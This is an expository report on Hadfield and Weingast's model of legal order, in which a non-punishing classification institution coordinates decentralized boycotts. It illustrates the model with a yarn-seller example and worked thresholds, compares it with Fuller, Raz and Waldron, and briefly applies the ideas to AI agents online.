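# Public classification of conduct and the decentralized enforcement of rules, among people and AI agents

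## What is a classification institution?

A classification institution is a person or body that publicly declares which conduct is wrongful and which is not. It can be a court or a village elder, and it does not need the power to punish. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) uses the term in a theory of law, and criticizes the common practice in legal economics and political science of treating law as whatever rules a government enforces. In this theory, law can exist without a government if ordinary people punish wrongdoing themselves and all rely on the same classification institution to learn what counts as wrongdoing.

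### A cheated customer and no police

Suppose a town has one yarn seller and two weavers, who buy from him separately and pay in advance. One week the seller sends one weaver's yarn by a cheaper carrier and keeps the saving, and the yarn arrives five days late. The town has no police, and the weavers have no joint fund to hire a guard or a debt collector, so each can only stop buying for a while. If only the weaver whose yarn was late stops, the seller still comes out ahead and will do the same again, but if both stop for a week, he loses more than he saved.

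This example illustrates a situation that Hadfield and Weingast model. The outcome depends on whether the weaver whose own delivery came on time joins in punishing the seller. She would lose a week's work by going without yarn, and her sacrifice would not get the other weaver's money back. In a town with twenty weavers, she would have a further reason not to join, because she would benefit just as much from an honest seller if the other nineteen did the punishing.

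The theory requires third-party punishment, a penalty imposed by someone the wrong did not harm. This is common in daily life, as when a passenger tells off a stranger for pushing in front of somebody else. When many actors each penalize the same wrongdoer, this report calls it collective punishment. The term here does not mean punishing a whole group for what one member did.

People may join a boycott simply because they like to see wrongdoers punished. There is decent experimental evidence for this, since subjects in many cultures will give up money to punish bad behavior. Hadfield and Weingast choose not to rely on this explanation, because a theory that starts from a taste for justice still has to explain where the taste came from. They assume instead that buyers care only about their own trade. Roughly, they argue that these buyers join a boycott because it shows everyone that the threat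 of boycotts still holds, and they will want that protection later.

The other difficulty is that the weavers may not agree that anything wrong has happened, even if both are eager to punish. A weaver with a full storeroom hardly notices a five-day delay, but one who orders yarn to arrive on the morning she needs it may lose a customer. The seller may believe that the bargain left the choice of carrier to him. Hadfield and Weingast call each buyer's private way of judging such things her idiosyncratic logic, and assume that no one else can observe it.

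The weaver gains little by publicly accusing the seller of cheating her. Her neighbor cannot tell whether the complaint is fair or fussy. Worse, the seller could not have predicted the complaint, and a penalty he cannot foresee will not change what he does.

### Classifying without enforcing

Suppose the town has a dyer whom everyone consults about trade quarrels, and she announces that yarn more than four days late counts as a breach. She doesn't punish anyone or employ anyone who does. But both weavers and the seller can now all classify a five-day delay as a breach, and the seller can do so before he picks a carrier. The dyer is the town's classification institution, and each of her public classifications, whether of one act or of a type of act, is a ruling.

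Hadfield and Weingast took the word "classification" from machine learning, where a classifier is a function that assigns data to one of a fixed set of labels. Their example is a spam filter, which sorts mail into spam and not spam. A classification institution sorts conduct in the same way, with labels such as lawful and unlawful, or punishable and not punishable. They use the term "common logic" for the whole scheme of classifications the institution produces, including the reasoning people can use to work out cases it has not yet decided.

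Classifying conduct is separate from enforcing the classification, though this is easy to miss in a modern state, where the judge who finds against a defendant can also order officers to seize his car. The separation is clearer in Scrabble, where the dictionary determines whether a word is valid and the players remove the tiles if it isn't. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) includes both parts in its definition of normativity, in which people classify some actions as sanctionable and others as not, and then punish those who do the sanctionable things. Either part can fail while the other works. A town may have clear rulings that nobody enforces, or many people who are willing to punish but who punish different things.

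Decentralized enforcement consists of penalties that result from the separate decisions of ordinary actors, without police or a joint organization. These penalties can include boycotts, gossip, mockery and withheld invitations. In a passage reproduced on the economics website Econlib, Hadfield and Weingast describe such sanctions as ones that individuals impose "not in an official capacity". A constable is therefore enforcing the dyer's ruling in a decentralized way when he stops buying from the yarn seller because he wants reliable yarn, but not when he arrests the seller.

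Hadfield and Weingast allow for legal orders that use official force, and they think a dedicated enforcement agency may make an order more stable or undermine it. They leave the police out of their model to see how much a shared classification can do without police.

### What has to be true of everyone at once

Three ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, carry most of the argument.

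An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no one gains by changing only their own. If everyone on an escalator stands on the right and walks on the left, a person who stands on the left gets jostled, so she stands on the right too. An equilibrium need not be good. In the yarn town, it is also an equilibrium for the seller to cheat when he can and for nobody to boycott him, because a weaver who boycotts alone loses a week's trade and changes nothing. Hadfield and Weingast call that outcome disorder.

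In a coordination game, each player does best by matching the others, and the only difficulty is that they can match in more than one way. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station could meet at the clock or in the ticket hall, and each wants to go wherever the other goes. Several earlier theorists modeled law this way, as an announcement that picks one of the possible meeting places. Hadfield and Weingast reply that punishment is a harder problem. The friends would rather meet anywhere than not meet, but a weaver might prefer a town with no boycotts to one in which she keeps giving up yarn to support a dyer whose rulings never address the wrongs she fears. She will take part only if the dyer's classifications agree with her own often enough to make up for the lost yarn, a condition Hadfield and Weingast call sufficient convergence.

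Common knowledge means that everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. For example, a manager who emails ten employees by blind copy informs all ten, but if she lists their addresses openly, each can also see that the other nine received the message. If the dyer whispered her ruling to each weaver in private, each would know that the seller had done wrong, but neither could be sure that the other knew. A weaver who doubts that the other will stop buying has reason to keep buying herself. Announcing the ruling aloud on market day removes that doubt.

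It must also be common knowledge that everyone consults the same dyer. A second respected dyer with different views on lateness would bring the uncertainty back, even if everyone heard them both. For the same reason, Hadfield and Weingast think the arrangement can tolerate only a little vagueness. A weaver might accept some doubt about how a case will be decided, but she must also be confident that the others predict the same result and that they expect her to predict it, and vagueness adds doubt to each of these judgments.

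### Legal order, and how it differs from custom

Hadfield and Weingast's definition of legal order comes down to two conditions. An identifiable body deliberately classifies conduct as wrongful or not, and people largely avoid the wrongful acts because of that classification.

The word "because" excludes rulings that people would follow anyway. Everyone would obey a ruling against eating gravel, but their obedience would prove nothing about the body that issued it. The word "largely" allows for some violations, since a legal order can survive a fair amount of theft but not general indifference to the body's rulings. A legal code that no one heeds fails the test, however well drafted it is. Hadfield and Weingast believe that something like this happened in many poor and post-Soviet countries, where foreign donors spent heavily over two decades on Western-style statutes and courts, with mostly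 disappointing results. Others attribute the failures to weak political support or local culture. The definition does explain how a country could have all the institutions and still lack legal order, because that order is an equilibrium made up of what people do and what they expect of one another, which donors cannot supply.

Neither condition requires police or a government, and many scholars would disagree with the definition on this point. Robert Ellickson, who studied how ranchers in Shasta County, California, settle their disputes, described their arrangements as cooperation in the absence of law, because he took law to mean rules that a government enforces. Hadfield and Weingast's definition might well lead to the same conclusion, but that would depend on whether any identifiable body had laid down the ranchers' rules, rather than on whether a government enforced them.

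The two conditions alone are probably too broad, because a tyrant who issued consistent orders to a frightened population would satisfy both. Hadfield and Weingast therefore also require the classifying body to have what they call legal attributes, such as stability, clarity and openness to argument. They derive these attributes from what the punishers need.

*What is Law?*, a short post on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market that summarizes Hadfield and Weingast's original article, describes the model's result as an existence proof. The result shows that such an order is possible in principle, but does not predict that one will appear. Hadfield and Weingast say that they do not yet know how to build legal order in a place that lacks it.

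Custom can also produce orderly conduct, and people readily punish breaches of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take an example from ethnographers of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men make arrows between 1.4 and 1.7 meters long and fletch them only with dark feathers. One man makes his 2.3 meters long and uses bright feathers. The others mock him, and he alone among the men keeps apart from village life. His arrows injure no one, so all the mockery is third-party punishment. The account mentions no chief or council that laid down the rule. A newcomer would have to learn it by watching what the men do and whom they mock.

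This is a spontaneous order, in which the classification grows out of repeated practice and no particular person creates it. In a deliberate order someone does, and this matters when the rule needs to change. For Awá arrows to get longer, many men would have to change their habits and what they find ridiculous, each without knowing whether the rest would follow. The dyer can announce on Monday that the limit is now two days instead of four. If the weavers still think her rulings are worth backing, the seller will be looking for a faster carrier by the end of the week. Law interests economists and political scientists because of this capacity to change conduct on purpose. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had something close to this in mind in 1961 when he argued that a legal system needs rules for making and changing rules as well as rules of conduct.

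The boundary between the two is not sharp. Elders who only recite their village's customs may start to settle doubtful cases. Once the villagers treat their decisions as final, the village has a classification institution, even if hardly any of its rules are new.

### What "legible" means

A classification is legible when an actor can find out, easily and in advance, how it will apply to a given piece of conduct. Advance notice mainly benefits the seller, because a ruling he discovers only after the yarn has left cannot affect his choice of carrier. Everyone benefits when the answer is easy to get, since a weaver who must spend three days tracking down the dyer's view of each delivery will soon stop asking.

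Publishing a rule's text does not always make the rule legible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a numerical speed limit leaves room for argument about whether a driver broke it, for instance over whether visibility was poor or children were nearby. They also warn that the rules people actually enforce can drift away from the announced ones. They therefore use "legible" more broadly, to include whether an observer can tell which acts are actually punished. The narrower sense separates how a body will classify an act from whether anyone will do anything about it, since an actor may want to know both. A rule can be legible in this sense without being common knowledge, because each weaver might easily look it up and still have no idea whether the other ever does.

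The traders in the yarn town need rules that are legible to them. Political scientists use "legibility" in nearly the opposite sense. For James Scott, it is a state's ability to read its population through land maps, official surnames and registers of births. Hadfield (2026) follows Scott in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* when she proposes that developers register their most advanced AI models with the government, which would make the models legible to the state.

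Both kinds of reading have become harder with AI agents, programs that take a general instruction and act on it with little supervision. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes agents that can already act for their users across much of life online, under a patchwork of rules written for older technology, including anti-bot rules. When such an agent breaks an agreement, Hadfield notes, the other side may be unable to identify its user and so may not know whom to sue. Even if the user were known, courts would struggle with parties that can make and break agreements in seconds, thousands of times a day. Other agents in the market can respond just as quickly by refusing to deal with the agent that broke the agreement, which puts them in the position of the second weaver.

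## How can a body that cannot punish deter wrongdoing?

A body that cannot punish can deter wrongdoing if those who can punish use its rulings to decide when to act together, and if each of them has a selfish reason to take part. *What is Law? A Coordination Model of the Characteristics of Legal Order* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) proves that both conditions can hold at once, even when there are no police and no one values justice for its own sake.

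### The players and the order of moves

The model expresses the yarn town example in symbols. The weavers are buyers A and B, the yarn seller is S, and each period is one week, repeated forever. A delivery is worth V to a buyer, who pays the price P in advance. In some weeks, S has one chance to save an amount c by doing the job more cheaply for one of the buyers. If that buyer judges the result wrongful, the delivery is worth nothing to her and she has lost the P she paid.

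Hadfield and Weingast use no numbers, so the figures in this table are only an illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Worth of a proper delivery to a buyer | 100 |
| P | Price, paid in advance | 60 |
| c | Cost of proper performance, which the seller can sometimes avoid | 35 |
| θ | Weekly chance that the seller can save c in a way a given buyer judges wrongful | 0.2 |
| δ | Discount factor, the value today of 1 received next week | 0.9 |
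| r | Share of the wrongs against a buyer, as she sees them, that the institution also condemns | varies |
| ρ | Probability that the other buyer will not join a boycott | varies |

The letters I and R stand for two ways of judging. A buyer's idiosyncratic logic, I, can take account of anything about the deal, including the packaging and what the two sides wrote to each other beforehand. Hadfield and Weingast treat the dyer's common logic, R, as an institution and not just a list of rules, because the way a body hears evidence affects its decisions. Their candidates for this institution include village elders, English common law and the Archbishop of Hamburg.

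Nobody can inspect R directly. People see its past rulings, or incomplete rules, and use these to predict how it would classify a new case. The model assumes they all make the same prediction.

Each week the seller and buyer A go through the following steps, and the seller and buyer B do the same at the same time.

1. A decides whether to buy, and pays if she does.
2. The seller finds out whether he has a chance to save c.
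3. He chooses how to perform, after checking privately how R would probably classify each option.
4. Both buyers see what he did.
5. A announces that the delivery was wrongful if she thinks so, and otherwise stays silent.
6. If A has complained, the institution announces whether the delivery was wrongful under R.

The institution therefore rules only when a buyer complains, and any penalty has to come from the buyers in a later week.

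The penalty in the model is a one-week boycott, but the argument works with any penalty that victims can impose separately and that harms both sides. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that the seller could equally be a feudal lord and the buyers his serfs, who work the land and risk him taking more of the harvest than he should.

### Why private judgment is not enough

In the simplest plan, both buyers would stay away for a week whenever either felt cheated. A seller who expected this would not cheat, and in theory the plan is an equilibrium. Hadfield and Weingast give two reasons why it would fail in practice.

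The threat of a boycott is not credible. Once the bad delivery has arrived, A's money is gone. Buying yarn is worth (1−θ)V − P a week on average, or 20 in the example, even from a seller who cheats at every opportunity. A boycott costs each buyer that 20 and gains her nothing, because the seller faces the same choices afterwards as before. Both buyers would do better to keep buying, and the seller can work this out. The equilibrium is therefore not what game theorists call subgame perfect, which requires that every threat be worth carrying out if the time came.

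A standard remedy is to punish people who fail to punish. The seller has no incentive to punish buyers who fail to boycott him, because at a fixed price he gains nothing from being deterred. Hadfield and Weingast's draft of March 2011 also rules out punishment of these buyers by other buyers, partly because buyers have no shared standard for deciding when a boycott was due.

Second, A's judgment is private, so B cannot tell when to boycott and the seller cannot tell what to avoid. Hadfield and Weingast think most game-theoretic models of reputation leave out this difficulty because they assume everyone already agrees on what counts as cheating. Their criticism includes a well-known model that Weingast wrote with Paul Milgrom and Douglass North.

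### When a boycott is worth joining

Suppose instead that both buyers stay away for one week after either of them receives a delivery that is wrongful under R. Hadfield and Weingast call this strategy R.

The seller earns P − c, or 25, from each buyer he serves properly, and saves c, or 35, by cheating one of them. If one buyer then stays away for a week, he loses 25 a week later, which is worth 22.5 to him now, so cheating still pays. If both stay away, he loses 45 in present value, and cheating no longer pays. In general, one boycotter is too few when c > δP/(1+δ), and two are enough when c < 2δ(P − c), or c < 2δP/(1+2δ). The 2011 draft states both limits as its first condition. In the example, the limits are about 28.4 and 38.6, and the saving of 35 lies between them.

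A buyer has to compare two futures. If nobody ever boycotts, she gets her 20 a week. If she boycotts now, and this secures a future in which the seller avoids everything R condemns, she gives up 20 this week and suffers fewer wrongs from next week on. Those wrongs cost her θV a week on average, which also happens to be 20, and R prevents a share r of them. A steady weekly gain that starts next week is worth δ/(1−δ) times the weekly amount, or nine times at δ = 0.9. She should therefore join if

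rθV × δ/(1−δ) ≥ (1−θ)V − P

In the example this is 180r ≥ 20. Solving for r gives the general condition:

r ≥ ((1−δ)/δ) × ((1−θ)V − P)/(θV)

R is sufficiently convergent for a buyer when r is at or above this threshold, which is 0.11 in the example. The draft uses the same formula as its condition for a buyer who joins a boycott someone else started.

This bar is low, since the weavers would give up a week's trade to support a dyer who condemned only one in nine of the wrongs they care about. The seller would go on committing the other eight, so a weaver's weekly risk of a bad delivery would fall only from 20 percent to about 17.8 percent. That small improvement is worth a boycott because it lasts forever and the weavers are patient. At δ = 0.5, a permanent weekly gain is worth only as much as a single week's gain, so r would have to be 1 and the dyer would have to condemn every wrong they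 care about. The seller would also be harder to deter, because two boycotters would then cost him only 25, and a saving of 35 would tempt him however good the rulings were.

The threshold also depends on θ, the risk of wrongs. If θ were 0.1, the weaver would have less to gain from deterrence and more to lose from a week without yarn, so r would have to be at least 0.33. If θ were below 0.04, even a perfect match would not justify a boycott. If θ were 0.4 or higher, the weavers would no longer gain from buying from an undeterred seller, a case the model excludes.

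In the formula, a higher price also lowers the threshold, but only because it reduces the weekly profit the buyer gives up by boycotting. At a price of 70, a boycott would cost her 10 instead of 20, which would halve the threshold. Hadfield and Weingast instead attribute the effect to the larger loss a buyer suffers when she pays for a worthless delivery.

### What a missed boycott reveals

The calculation assumed that holding a boycott preserves deterrence and that missing one ends it. Without that assumption, the earlier objection still applies, because a one-week boycott does not change what the seller can gain by cheating later.

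Hadfield and Weingast's answer depends on r being private, meaning that only B knows how well the dyer's rulings suit her. A and the seller believe there is a probability of 1 − ρ that R is still sufficiently convergent for her. Everyone also believes that a buyer will boycott if, and only if, R is sufficiently convergent for her. So if B keeps buying after a delivery that is wrongful under R, A and the seller conclude that R is no longer sufficiently convergent for her and that she will not boycott in future either. Because A cannot deter the seller alone, she then has no reason to boycott, and the seller expects neither buyer to do so.

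B stays away, giving up 20, so that the others keep believing she will act next time. She has this reason whether the wrong was done to her or to A, so buyers who care nothing for each other can end up punishing wrongs against each other.

The same reasoning could not support the plan based on private judgment, because everybody already knows that B's own judgment suits her and she has no need to signal it. The signal works under R because the others are unsure whether R suits her, so Hadfield and Weingast set ρ above zero. If the others were certain that R suited her, they could treat a missed boycott as a lapse and keep expecting her to take part. Both she and A could then safely skip the boycott.

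When the equilibrium works, the seller avoids whatever R condemns, so the buyers have to carry out their threat to boycott him only if he makes a mistake. Complaints continue, however, because he still does things that a buyer resents and R allows. Complainants should therefore lose nearly every case, except where the seller has misjudged how R would rule. A run of such defeats may convince a buyer that R suits her less well than she had thought. In the 2012 article, support for R can fade in this way even though R stays the same, because buyers learn more about it from each new ruling.

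In the model, buyers estimate how well R will serve them over the whole future, so weavers treat one missed boycott as a buyer's permanent rejection of R. Real weavers might be more forgiving, which would weaken a buyer's incentive to boycott. If deterrence returned five weeks after a missed boycott, r would have to be at least about 0.27 for the boycott to be worth its cost. If it returned after one week, no r would be high enough, because a buyer could save at most 18 by boycotting and the boycott costs 20.

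### Doubt about the other buyer

ρ has a modest effect on a buyer. She bears the loss from the boycott either way, but benefits only if the other buyer also still supports R, so the threshold for r is divided by 1 − ρ. The threshold rises from 0.11 to 0.14 when ρ is 0.2, and only to 0.22 even when ρ is 0.5.

The seller's behavior is more sensitive. If each buyer will stay away with probability 1 − ρ, his expected loss from a boycott falls from 45 to 45(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.2 the loss is 36, only 1 more than the 35 he saves by cheating. He cheats once ρ passes 0.22. This limit is low partly because 35 is near the top of the range in which two boycotters can deter him. If he could save only 30, the limit would be 0.33.

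This calculation follows the proof in the 2011 draft, which counts the seller's profits only in the week of the offence and the week after. That is enough when a boycott is certain. When it isn't, the calculation leaves out what the seller gains if the buyers fail to boycott. He would then be free to cheat from then on, and under the equilibrium strategies he would do so. If the dyer condemns everything the weavers condemn, this freedom is worth about 113 to the seller in the example, so he would lose little by cheating once to test whether both weavers still support her. When the possibility of gaining this freedom is counted, he would be tempted to cheat once ρ passed about 0.04.

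The equilibrium can still exist if ρ is small enough. But it probably holds only at much lower levels of doubt than the two-week calculation implies, and as doubt grows, another condition fails before the buyers become unwilling to punish.

### How much the assumptions matter

In the model both buyers must take part, so neither can leave the punishing to the other, but weavers in a larger town could. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge this, but reply that free riding would still have a drawback for the weaver, because it would make the others less confident that R still had support. They conjecture, but do not prove, that deterrence could survive if so few people were in a position to punish each wrong that any absence would be noticed. They cite an evolutionary model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which punishers first signal that they are willing, and so avoid punishing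 when too few others are ready. Hadfield and Weingast's conjecture seems reasonable for a village, but less so for a market with thousands of anonymous buyers.

The need for two boycotters also depends on limiting each boycott to one week. If a single weaver stayed away for two weeks, the seller would lose 42.75, again more than he saves. Hadfield and Weingast say that joint punishment will often be cheaper or more useful, and it has an advantage here, since a lone boycotter can protect only herself. She would still need the dyer, because the seller has to know in advance which conduct will drive her away.

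Prices are fixed in the model. In a real market, buyers might pay more to a seller with a good record, which would give him something to lose even without a boycott. Hadfield and Weingast focus on the wrongdoing that remains after bargaining over terms, and they argue that their result holds as long as some remains. But the fixed price removes one possible supporter of the institution, the seller, who might want the dyer's rulings to have force if he could charge more for reliably good yarn.

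The draft also has no false complaints, because a buyer who complains gets a ruling but no money and so has no motive to complain about a delivery that satisfied her. It explicitly leaves out buyers who threaten to set off a boycott to extract a payment. Real courts award damages, and such threats are a familiar problem.

Partly for this reason, r measures only one kind of error. It falls when R permits something the buyer resents, but not when R condemns something harmless. A dyer who declared every cost saving wrongful would have an r of 1 for both weavers. The seller would have to give up even the savings that hurt nobody, and with a fixed price he could not pass on the cost. The buyers would have no incentive to reject such a dyer. The model therefore gives a reason for rulings to serve the people who punish, but not for them to be fair to the person who might be punished.

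### Who proposes the rules?

The result shows that an equilibrium can exist, and its conditions on R are fairly permissive. In the example, any R with an r of at least 0.11 for both weavers could support an equilibrium if the weavers had little enough doubt about each other. Several dyers with quite different views might qualify. The 2012 article assumes that buyers already expect each other to follow R and does not explain how they came to expect this.

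The 2011 draft models an earlier stage, before the buyers and the seller expect joint boycotts. The seller has made a delivery that at least one available institution would call wrongful. In week 1, buyer A boycotts alone and announces that she is following the rulings of one institution, R. In week 2, A continues her boycott and buyer B decides whether to join. If B joins, both buyers and the seller expect from week 3 onward that any delivery R condemns will lead to a joint boycott. Until then, the seller cheats at every opportunity.

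Going first is expensive. A gives up two weeks of trade, worth 38 in the example after discounting, and does not know whether B will follow. If p is the probability A assigns to B's joining, the draft's condition for A is

r ≥ (1/p) × ((1−δ²)/δ²) × ((1−θ)V − P)/(θV)

When p is 1, A needs an r of about 0.23, roughly twice what B needs to join. If A thinks B is equally likely to join or refuse, she needs 0.47. A would most like an institution that matches her views, but it must also suit B well enough for B to support it, and A cannot look up B's views. A therefore has a reason not to choose rules that favor her too much.

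The draft also has a different explanation for why support might later fade, which is that the buyers' own needs change. A buyer who once ignored packaging might start to care about it after reorganizing her warehouse, and rulings that used to suit her would then suit her less.

This version shows how a town can fail to start a boycott. If A thinks there is less than about a 23 percent chance that B will follow, she will not begin one, even in support of a dyer whose views exactly match her own. The seller then keeps cheating them both, although B might have joined if A had begun. This version still does not explain where the available institutions come from or which of them A will choose.

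## What properties must the classifier have?

A weaver gives up a week's yarn only if she expects the dyer's later rulings to prevent enough of the wrongs she fears. She has to predict rulings on deliveries that nobody has made yet, and how well she can do that depends on how the dyer reaches decisions. Hadfield and Weingast argue that a dyer who can keep the weavers boycotting will have the legal attributes, features that philosophers often associate with law.

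### Rulings a weaver can predict

Suppose one weaver plans to stop storing yarn and order each batch for the morning she needs it. Nobody else in town works this way, so the dyer has never considered how a late delivery would affect such a business. The dyer could not publish a complete list of wrongs, because she doesn't know about plans people have kept to themselves.

The weaver therefore needs general rulings, which she can use to reason about cases they do not describe. "Yarn more than four days late is a breach" is general because it applies whoever the buyer is and whatever else the bargain contains. A collection of past decisions can be general too, if a reader can work out the reasons behind them and apply those reasons to new facts. The 2012 article gives the common law as its example. If the rulings were not general, the weaver could memorize every one the dyer has made and still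 not be able to estimate r, the share of her future wrongs that the dyer will condemn.

The weaver also needs the rulings to be stable, because she bears the loss from a boycott this week and gets the benefit over the following years. Hadfield and Weingast do not calculate the effect of instability, but the figures from the yarn town allow a rough estimate. With steady rulings, r has to be at least 0.11. If there were a 10 percent chance each week that the dyer's views would change and never help the weaver again, r would have to be at least 0.23. If that chance were above about 44 percent, a boycott would not be worthwhile for the weaver even if the dyer agreed with her about everything. The dyer can still change individual rules, as long as the weavers expect her later rulings to suit them about as well as before.

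Prospectivity means that today's classifications apply to later conduct. Every ruling on a complaint comes after the delivery, but this does no harm if the seller could have predicted the ruling from what the dyer had already said. A dyer who kept condemning past deliveries on new grounds would deter nothing.

Congruence means that the dyer decides cases by the principles she announces. If she announces a four-day limit and then excuses a six-day delay because the carrier is pleasant, the seller may start choosing carriers for their pleasantness. The weavers also learn that her announcements are poor evidence of how she will decide.

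### One answer to each case

Two weavers can both be good at predicting how the dyer will rule and still fail to act together if they predict different rulings in the same case. Clear, consistent rules make this less likely, but the rules of any complicated trade have gaps. The model therefore requires a recognized way of arriving at a single answer, even when that answer is not obvious. Hadfield and Weingast call this authoritative stewardship. The authoritative steward is the arbiter whose decision settles the matter when the rules leave room for doubt. The 2012 article suggests that this is why an established legal system in a complex society usually has one supreme court.

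A body that classifies conduct is a classification institution even if it lacks stewardship. Two equally respected dyers with no way to settle their differences could both be classification institutions, but neither would be an authoritative steward. Hadfield and Weingast think some legal reforms fail for a similar reason. People who are unsure whether their neighbors will follow the new courts or the old customs have little reason to support the new courts.

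The harm an unclear rule does depends on who disagrees about it. If the seller reads the four-day limit more generously than the weavers do, he may deliver late in good faith and suffer a boycott. The weavers already put up with some wrongs, so they can treat an occasional misunderstanding like this as a slightly lower r.

Disagreement between the weavers does more damage. In the model, a weaver misses a boycott only if the dyer's rulings no longer suit her. If weavers can also make honest mistakes in reading a case, a missed boycott is much weaker evidence that she has given up on the dyer. Suppose A believes there is a 5 percent chance that B has given up, and a 10 percent chance that B would misread a given case even if she hadn't. After one missed boycott, A should think it about 34 percent likely that B has given up. After a second in a row, the figure is about 84 percent.

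The 2012 article suggests, but does not prove, that an order might survive if the weavers waited for several missed boycotts before concluding that support was gone. Waiting has a drawback that the article does not discuss. If B knows that A will attribute one missed boycott to a misreading, B has less to lose by skipping a boycott and buying her yarn as usual. Ambiguity therefore makes a boycott less informative and gives each weaver less reason to join one.

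A steward who rules quickly on every complaint avoids most of this trouble. The 2012 article makes the stronger assumption that the seller and the weavers can all get a definite classification before they choose what to do. If a court took two years to decide, they would all have to guess.

### An impartial judge and an open hearing

The 2012 article concludes that the reasoning should be impersonal, so that the same facts lead to the same classification whoever works through them. A dyer could be consistent and still be the only person able to say what she will decide. In a town of three traders, they could ask her before each delivery. But the article argues that asking takes effort, that a weaver may have to reveal plans she would rather keep private, and that one dyer could not answer everybody in a large market. With impersonal reasoning, a weaver might still pay a lawyer to work out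 the classification, provided that another competent lawyer would reach the same answer.

The people who run the institution should also be neutral, with no stake in the outcome of a case. If the dyer owes the seller money, everyone must also guess whether the debt will affect the judgment. A therefore has a reason not to propose her own private judgment as the town's standard, since she would have a stake in each of her own complaints.

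This argument for neutrality is limited, because a judge can be both biased and predictable. The need for predictability rules out hidden or erratic bias but allows a good deal of open bias. If the whole town knows that the dyer always rules for her cousin, there is no ambiguity about how a dispute with the cousin will be decided. The weavers might still abandon the dyer, but only if they lost so much to the cousin that r fell below the threshold.

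The remaining attribute is an open process with public reasoning, which matters most to people like the weaver who orders for the morning. The dyer cannot write this weaver's circumstances into the rules beforehand, so the weaver wants to know that she can explain them when a dispute comes up and argue that the existing principles protect her. Other weavers want to hear the dyer's reasons because they can learn more from them than from a bare verdict about how the dyer would treat their own complaints. If the dyer refused to hear anyone, the weavers with the most unusual businesses would probably expect the least from her and be the first to stop boycotting.

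### Whose wrongs the rulings must cover

In this model, a common logic is universal if it addresses everyone's rights and obligations in some way, though it does not have to treat people alike. If the dyer condemned only wrongs against A, B would refuse to join boycotts, so the dyer's rulings have to cover both A and B.

This holds only because a boycott by one buyer does not deter the seller. The 2012 article describes what follows when there is a third buyer, C, and a boycott by A and B is still enough to deter him. If A and B belong to the elite and C is a peasant, the common logic can classify a bad delivery as wrong only when the victim is A or B. The seller may then cheat C whenever he has the chance. C can stop buying, but that does not deter him, and A and B have no reason of their own to help her.

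C's position improves if A and B come to need her. In one case in the article, the seller can sell to only two of the three buyers the following week, and every pair is equally likely. In the yarn town, each boycotter he faces costs him 22.5 in present value, and cheating saves him 35. If all three buyers boycott, he always faces two boycotters and loses 45, so cheating doesn't pay. If C keeps buying, he faces two boycotters a third of the time and one the rest of the time. His average loss is then 30, and cheating pays again. To deter him, A and B therefore need rulings that C is willing to support.

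Even a buyer whose help is essential may get very little in return. In the original town with two weavers, B would still join the boycotts if she was sure that A would too, even if the dyer condemned every wrong against A and only one in nine of the wrongs against B.

Hadfield and Weingast conjecture that a common logic is more likely to last if it is about abstract buyers rather than named people. A dyer who does not know the buyers' private judgments cannot tell whose complaints to favor, and almost everyone agrees about gross wrongs such as taking the money and delivering nothing. This seems reasonable for a market of strangers, but less so for a village where anyone can tell a landowner from a peasant.

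### The same features in Fuller, Raz and Waldron

In *The Morality of Law*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1964) used an inept king named Rex to illustrate eight ways to fail to make law. The blog post *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists them: deciding every issue ad hoc, keeping rules from the people they affect, abusing retroactive legislation, writing rules nobody can understand, making contradictory rules, demanding the impossible, changing the rules too often, and applying rules differently from how they were announced. Pomona College's course notes *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024) explain that each failure points to a feature that Fuller thought laws must have.

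Seven of the eight features reappear among the attributes in the model. The eighth, that people must be able to do what the rules demand, is missing. It isn't an issue in the yarn town, where the seller can always perform properly if he pays the cost. But the weavers would have good reason to want it too. If the dyer condemned delays caused by snow on the mountain pass, the weavers would lose a week's yarn after every snowfall without deterring any delays.

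Congruence has a slightly narrower meaning here than it did for Fuller. He was concerned with whether official action matches the declared rule, and in a modern state this includes what the police do. The dyer has no officers, so congruence requires only that she rule as she said she would. Whether the weavers then boycott depends on their own incentives.

Fuller and Joseph Raz differ more over why the features matter. Fuller thought that officials must respect them to govern by rules at all, and that governing this way treats people as responsible agents who can direct their own lives. He called the features the inner morality of law. Raz started from the idea of law as a tool for guiding behavior, and nobody can follow a secret rule or one that changes every week. *The Rule of Law and its Limits* similarly describes the rule of law as requiring law that "can actually guide human conduct".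 Raz compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which is useful whatever one cuts. But he also accepted that the rule of law helps protect people's dignity, so he was closer to Fuller than the knife comparison suggests.

Jeremy Waldron puts more weight on procedure. Hadfield and Weingast report that he would add a hearing before an impartial tribunal, the right to present evidence and legal arguments, and a reasoned explanation of the decision. He thinks respect for people as thinking beings requires these procedures. *Declaring Law* (2025) offers another justification for Fuller's features by matching them to maxims of successful communication. For example, clarity and constancy come under the maxim of manner, which concerns how something is said.

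A secret rule shows how these justifications differ. Raz would object that the seller cannot follow it, and Fuller would add that it fails to treat him as responsible for his own choices. In the model, a secret rule also leaves B unsure whether A will boycott. The rule is flawed on all of these accounts, but they differ on people who live under the rulings and whose help nobody needs. Waldron's argument for a hearing applies to C, the peasant, as much as to anyone else, while the model provides no reason to give her one.

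Hadfield and Weingast also disagree with Raz about how much authority a legal system must claim. Raz held that legal systems claim authority over every type of behavior and over other institutions. A medieval merchant guild might claim neither kind of authority, but Hadfield and Weingast would still call its order legal if it met their conditions.

### What the proof covers

The proof in the 2012 article assumes that everyone predicts the same classification and can get a definite ruling before acting. If the conditions that make a boycott worth joining also hold, the threat of boycotts can deter the seller. Under those conditions, clear and unique classification is sufficient for deterrence, even without the other attributes.

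| Attribute or claim | Related idea | Basis in the 2012 article |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and uniqueness | Fuller on clarity and contradiction | Sufficient, given the boycott conditions |
| Generality | Fuller on ad hoc decisions | Assumption that people can predict new cases |
| Stability | Fuller and Raz | Assumption that the common logic stays the same |
| Prospectivity and congruence | Fuller and Raz | Informal argument from the need to predict |
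| Universality | Fuller has no exact equivalent | Follows from the model, but only for essential punishers |
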